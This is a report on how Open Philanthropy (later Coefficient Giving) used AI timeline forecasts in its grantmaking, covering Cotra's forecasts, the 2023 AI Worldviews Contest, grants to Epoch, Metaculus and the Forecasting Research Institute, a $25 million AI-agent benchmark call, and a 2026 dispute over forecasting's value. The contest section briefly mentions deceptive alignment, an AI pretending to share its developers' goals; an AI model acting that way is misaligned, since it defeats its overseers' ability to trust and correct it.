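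At the time, Cotra was working on a closely related problem, estimating how much the "last long-termist dollar" would reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is the last dollar the funder would spend on protecting the long-term future. The estimate would set a bar for grants today, because the funder should make a grant now only if it would do more good per dollar than that last dollar. Shorter timelines may lower the bar, since a funder with fewer years left has fewer chances to find good projects and may spend its last dollar on a worse one. This is the most direct way Cotra's timeline forecast could affect whether a grant is made, but in the AMA she gave no estimate and no example of a decision that used one.

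A shorter timeline should also change the kind of grant a funder prefers. Cotra guessed that her grantmaking colleagues would be excited to fund senior researchers who could train many younger ones, because the number of people working on the problem could then grow exponentially. Such training takes years to produce results, so these grants make good sense if AI is twenty years away but much less if it is three.

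### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy opened its AI Worldviews Contest, inviting outsiders to submit essays that might change its mind about two probabilities. The first was the chance that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less), would arrive by 2043. The second was the chance of a catastrophic loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 across six prizes and received 135 submissions.

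Schukraft (2023) published the results that September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and they surprised many readers. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect AGI within thirty years. The other went to a criticism of the idea that AI's abilities would suddenly outrun its alignment, an idea its supporters had defended by comparison with human evolution. Another winning essay put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1% by default. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament that Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its AI worldview.

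Yudkowsky later called this predictable. He argued that Open Philanthropy had asked for challenges and then given all the money to people who said AI was further off or less dangerous, when events were moving the other way. Schukraft had already said in the comments that the judges were looking for the best challenges to their own view, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were.

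That explains why sceptical essays won, but it does not explain as well why no essay arguing for earlier AI did. An argument for much earlier AI would also have challenged a funder whose best-known forecast had a median of 2050. One reader regretted that Hobbhahn's case for shortening Cotra's timelines had received so little attention. This is not enough to show bias, though. Nobody has published how many of the 135 entries argued for earlier dates or how good they were, and Schukraft accepted that a different panel might reasonably have picked different winners.

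The contest is weak evidence that forecasts changed funding. Ted Sanders, an entrant, pointed out that five of the six winning essays were about risk, not dates. Several readers thought the markets essay proved something obvious, since investors plainly weren't betting on AGI. Sanders defended it, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake have good reason to be right. When asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, Schukraft said the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". If the organisation had acted on the winning arguments, it would presumably have cut its AI work, but its chief executive later regretted having spent too little on it.

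### Who made the grants, and how fast they spent

Forecasting and grantmaking were largely separate jobs. Cotra joined the organisation in 2016 and, as she told 80,000 Hours, made her first grant more than six years later. She began making grants because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its charitable foundation could not honour its promises. In six weeks, she made about fifty grants to researchers who had been counting on that money.

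She had previously stayed away from technical safety grants partly because of how colleagues chose them. From 2015 to 2022, she said, most decisions relied on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She thought that was reasonable but wanted a fuller account of how each line of research would help. If her description is right, it fits neither side of the 2025 dispute well, because a grantmaker who backs promising people is not selecting projects for AI in 2050, as Yudkowsky's charge implies, or carefully selecting them for AI in 2030.

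Karnofsky was the main source of demand for the timelines research. Cotra thought different leaders would probably have paid an outside institute to do it. He discussed her work with her at length, but she compared him to an academic supervisor, interested in her results without making them part of a larger project. She said leaders' demand for such research fell somewhat after he left in 2023. In 2025, when she was advising Emily Oehlsen, the new head of the work on catastrophic risks, she felt for the first time that her manager needed an answer to act on.

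If forecasts drove spending, one would expect technical safety funding to have grown after Cotra shortened her timelines in August 2022. This is a rough test, because the programme also needed people to run it. By the end of that year everyone who had worked on the technical safety portfolio had left, some of them for the FTX Foundation, and it had no leader until Cotra took it over in late 2023. She then put much of her effort into a $25 million call for better tests of AI agents.

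Spending followed a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and in his review of that year Berger wrote that the rate of spending had been too slow and that the organisation was now "playing catchup". He attributed the delay mainly to the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and did not blame Cotra's median forecast. On the grants, he thought the organisation had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive.

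Berger's admission is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's view that a push to spend more would have been a mistake. They were talking about different years, and Karnofsky was objecting to indiscriminate spending, so they could both be right. Still, the admission suggests that Yudkowsky had a point about the amount of money, even if long timelines were not the cause.

A complete series of AI grants by year would not show whether the timeline forecasts changed what was funded. The budget could rise because timelines had shortened, because the organisation had hired more grantmakers or because there were more good researchers to fund, and all of these were happening at once. The public grants database has also become a less reliable measure, because it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the total across all causes in 2024.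 Separating these explanations would require internal budget papers that compared spending plans under different dates for transformative AI.

By early 2025, the organisation was considering whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster, because AI timelines seemed to have shortened. Berger called this a central and open question, and wrote that a major consideration would be whether staff could quickly find enough cost-effective projects to fund. Cotra had moved from grantmaking to tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. A new technical safety team was seeking proposals for at least $40 million in grants over the following months.

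## Paying others to forecast: Epoch, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

The outside groups that Open Philanthropy paid to forecast do quite different kinds of work. Epoch AI collects data on trends in machine learning and uses it to estimate how fast AI is advancing and how it may affect the economy. Metaculus runs its forecasting platform and organises tournaments on subjects that other organisations choose. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Josh Rosenberg founded with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, tests forecasting methods and collects predictions from experts and superforecasters. These are the main grants:

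| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute | December 2022 | $6,305,675 over three years | Advance forecasting as a tool for policy and for reducing existential risk | Global catastrophic risks |
| Epoch | April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | AI |
| Metaculus | 2024 | $2,750,000 | Improve its forecasting platform | Forecasting |
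| Metaculus | 2024 | $532,400 | Tournaments between people and language models | AI |
| Epoch | April 2024 | $4,132,488 over two years | General support | AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute | February 2025 | $10,080,000 over three years | Advance forecasting and make it more relevant to major policy decisions | Forecasting |
| Epoch | April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | Not stated |
| Epoch | October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | Not stated |

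Epoch has received the most money. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists nine grants from the funder since June 2022, totalling $47.8 million, with the latest making up almost half. Most of the money came from outside the forecasting programme. Open Philanthropy made the 2023 grant through its AI programme, and Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* and Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* list that programme as the source of two others. (Good Ventures dates the $4.1 million grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does.) Another $23.3 million came after the forecasting programme had closed, and a small grant in early 2023 came before it opened. Either programme could have paid for the remaining $11.3 million or so.

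Two large grants and five smaller awards to the Forecasting Research Institute total about $17.8 million. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* says the 2025 money was for research on how to forecast existential risks, for estimates of those risks and for work on early warning signs. The AI programme paid for some of the institute's other projects, including $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. Much of the spending on AI forecasts therefore did not depend on the forecasting programme.

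### The programme, from launch to closure

Open Philanthropy announced a separate forecasting programme in February 2024. Muehlhauser's AI governance team had previously handled the forecasting grants. The new team had two full-time members, Tereick and Prieto. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick 2024) gave the programme's main goal as improving high-stakes decisions. The team wanted to persuade more decision-makers to use forecasts, and to pay for accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly change their decisions. Tereick was unsure which kind of project would work best and expected to try several. The team would also keep supporting research on methods and the wider community of forecasters, because Tereick thought useful forecasting depended on both.

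The programme's last public call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, was for AI tools. The team planned to spend $8–10 million on AI forecasting systems and on aids to sound reasoning, such as fact-checkers. Applicants had a better chance if they could show that people making important decisions wanted their product.

The team asked for forecasts that were relevant as well as accurate, which is a demanding standard. Even in an important election, a candidate's chance of winning might rise from 45% to 60% without giving most organisations a reason to act differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful because a government can compare it with the forecast for a different tax.

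Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund. It said it would still review the proposals but expected to support fewer than it had planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving said it would keep making key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

Neither notice gives a reason. The organisation may have decided that forecasting did too little good, or only that its AI specialists should choose the AI forecasting grants. Either way, a forecasting project now has to compete with everything else an AI fund could support, which is harder for small groups whose work isn't mainly about AI. In the discussion under *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a member of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small forecasting group, said that two funders interested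 in its kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund, had both "closed fairly quickly".

### From a tournament to a $25 million call

The best-documented effect of an outside forecast on Open Philanthropy's grants began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For the tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together to forecast and debate catastrophic risks. They disagreed about the danger from AI, and the debate did little to change that. But sceptical and worried experts made the same forecasts of AI's scores on standard benchmarks, such as MATH (competition maths problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects).

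Rosenberg has said the forecasts also suggested that most existing benchmarks would saturate within a few years. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

Taken together, these findings were bad news for anyone who hoped that test scores would settle the argument about AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why:

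new odds = old odds × P(score if AI will soon transform the world) / P(score if it won't)

If people on both sides expect the same score, the fraction is about 1, and the score gives nobody much reason to change their mind. Suppose instead that everyone agreed that AI would have a 60% chance of passing a harder test if it was about to transform the world and a 10% chance if it wasn't. A pass would multiply the odds of transformation by six, so a sceptic who started at 5% would move to 24%. A failure would multiply them by 0.44, so a worried expert who started at 50% would drop to 31%. These numbers are invented, but Open Philanthropy wanted tests that worked this way.

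Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, invited grant applications for tests of AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Open Philanthropy wanted the tasks to resemble real professional work, and the hardest ones to take a human expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, so that tests could give some warning. It hoped high scores would make sceptics more open to the possibility of extreme near-term risks, and low scores would reassure worried people. It closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

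Rosenberg says the institute was told that the XPT played a role in conceiving and launching this call. The text of the call partly supports him. Open Philanthropy cited the tournament as an example of how people with different intuitions can debate the evidence without coming to agree. It also cited the tournament, along with a follow-up project, as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests can change people's minds.

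Open Philanthropy seems to have paid for that follow-up itself. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* describes a $150,000 grant, made in March 2023, to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk and identify the arguments behind their disagreement. If this is the same project, Open Philanthropy was using the research to justify a much larger programme within eight months of the grant.

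But the XPT was only one of several reasons for the call. Open Philanthropy began with the surprisingly rapid progress of models like GPT-4 and experts' disagreement about what would come next. It cited other researchers' criticisms of benchmarks and noted that the few existing tests of agents mostly used games or simple web tasks. Cotra, who wrote most of the text, might well have reached the same conclusion without a tournament. The $25 million is also an overestimate of the tournament's effect, since Open Philanthropy would presumably have spent the money on something else.

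The call was only for benchmarks, and Open Philanthropy named the XPT, a forecasting tournament, as an example of an ineligible project. It took proposals for expert forecasts through a separate call on the real-world effects of language models, which Coefficient Giving says closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants. Open Philanthropy thus spent more than twelve times as much on benchmarks as on the call that covered forecasts. That makes sense if the forecasters disagreed because they lacked good evidence, since asking more people would not have supplied it.

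The XPT's most useful result for Open Philanthropy was the pattern of agreement between the two sides. It would have been informative even if both sides had been wrong about the scores, which matters because the tournament's forecasts of AI progress were not very good.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The XPT's superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Cotra had predicted a cost of $1 billion for 2025. Steady growth to that figure from $1 million in 2019 would have passed $300 million in 2024, roughly nine times the superforecasters' estimate, and spending did grow about that fast. On this question, Open Philanthropy would have done much better to trust Cotra, its own researcher, than the tournament.

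Rosenberg concedes that this is part of a wider pattern. He has been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI's progress on benchmarks, which they often underestimate. He thinks documenting the error was useful, but identifying people whose forecasts deserve trust would be much more helpful. The institute is trying to find them through its expert panel. Until it does, a decision-maker who consults the average expert on AI progress should probably expect an underestimate.

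Metaculus has a different kind of record, from tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. Open Philanthropy supported a series of these through the benchmark call. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, as Metaculus calls AI forecasting systems. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

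| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons. By summer 2026 it was so small relative to the variation between questions that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked everyone separately, people still took the top four places, but professionals held six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier. Choosing the right bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

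The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result on ForecastBench, its own test of AI forecasting, in its July 2026 article *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Coefficient Giving's forecasting team had correctly predicted in its last call that AI forecasters would soon match or outperform top superforecasters, but its fund closed before the results came in.

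Rosenberg expects good forecasts to become more than a hundred times cheaper and faster with AI. That would weaken the case for paying large numbers of people to answer questions, and make it more important to choose questions that a decision depends on. It wouldn't help much with the longest-range forecasts about AI, because a good record over a few months is weak evidence that a bot or a person can predict the 2030s.

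### The 2026 dispute over value

In spring 2026, a forecaster who had been ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, with no demonstrable gains. Farm animal campaigners could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and malaria charities to lives saved, but the critic knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something the movement cared about.

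The critic thought that forecasting's supporters had started with a tool and gone looking for problems to use it on. If forecasts were useful, most of the money would have gone to teams answering important questions, but much of it had gone to platforms and software. Donors may reasonably back several long shots in the hope that one succeeds enormously, but they have to stop when none does. The critic suspected that forecasting survived because it was an enjoyable game that let people feel productive.

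The $100 million is a rough figure without a published breakdown. Open Philanthropy's grants to Metaculus and the institute total about $21 million, so most of the money would have to come from other grants and funders. The argument doesn't depend on the exact amount, because even $21 million should have produced something people can point to.

Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied at length and disclosed his conflict of interest at the start, since his organisation and his job depend on this kind of funding. He said that much of the institute's influence was confidential, but that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and had advised senior US national security officials. He said it had also completed research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its grantmaking, but he did not say which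 grants were involved or whether the research changed them. The benchmark call was the example he could discuss most openly.

The confidentiality is plausible, since companies and security officials rarely publish the advice they receive. But it means outsiders can't check the claims, and influence isn't always good. One commenter thought the companies' safety policies were poor and would probably have been much the same without the institute, and worried that superforecasters' low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI might have made them worse. Rosenberg said the institute had shared its case studies with its funders and let them judge the value. Coefficient Giving may therefore have seen much better evidence than the public has. If so, its decision to close the fund but keep making key forecasting grants suggests that its verdict was mixed.

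Rosenberg also objected to the comparison with hens and malaria, and thought the institute should be judged against policy think tanks or other producers of public information, such as Epoch and the statistics website Our World in Data. Their benefits are spread over many readers and are hard to measure. That is a fair point about what evidence to expect, but it doesn't show that the work is worth its cost. Another commenter replied that if most of the case for forecasting rests on AI, forecasting should have to beat other AI safety grants, which is a higher bar. Rosenberg broadly agreed that donors should consider forecasting and those grants together.

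He also conceded that the impact of forecasting had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it. Researchers still struggled to fit forecasts to the decisions policymakers face, and to combine numbers with the detailed research that would explain them. His studies had included too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, so they could not yet properly test that view against more gradual ones. He was unsure whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future to justify itself.

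An economist who works on another forecasting platform suggested making the argument more concrete by estimating, for each organisation that uses forecasts, what share of its budget they inform and how much they change the decisions within that share. Public figures allow a rough calculation for Coefficient Giving. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025, and a forum commenter counted $15.9 million in grants from the forecasting fund that year. If better AI grants were the only benefit, the forecasts would have had to make the $400 million do about 4% more good to cover their cost. If they informed only a tenth of that money, they would have had to make that tenth do about 40% more good.

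That is a lot to ask, though the fund was also meant to help governments and companies, and the benefits of research can last for years. AI safety giving is also growing. The bulletin projects that Coefficient Giving will spend $1 billion on it in 2026, when a 1.6% improvement across all the grants would cover the cost of the same amount of forecasting.

The critic welcomed the fund's closure but doubted that Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants would fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. The $22.7 million grant to Epoch in October was far larger than that, if Epoch's work counts as forecasting. Some people in the field class it as AI research instead, and by that definition forecasting has lost much more of its support.
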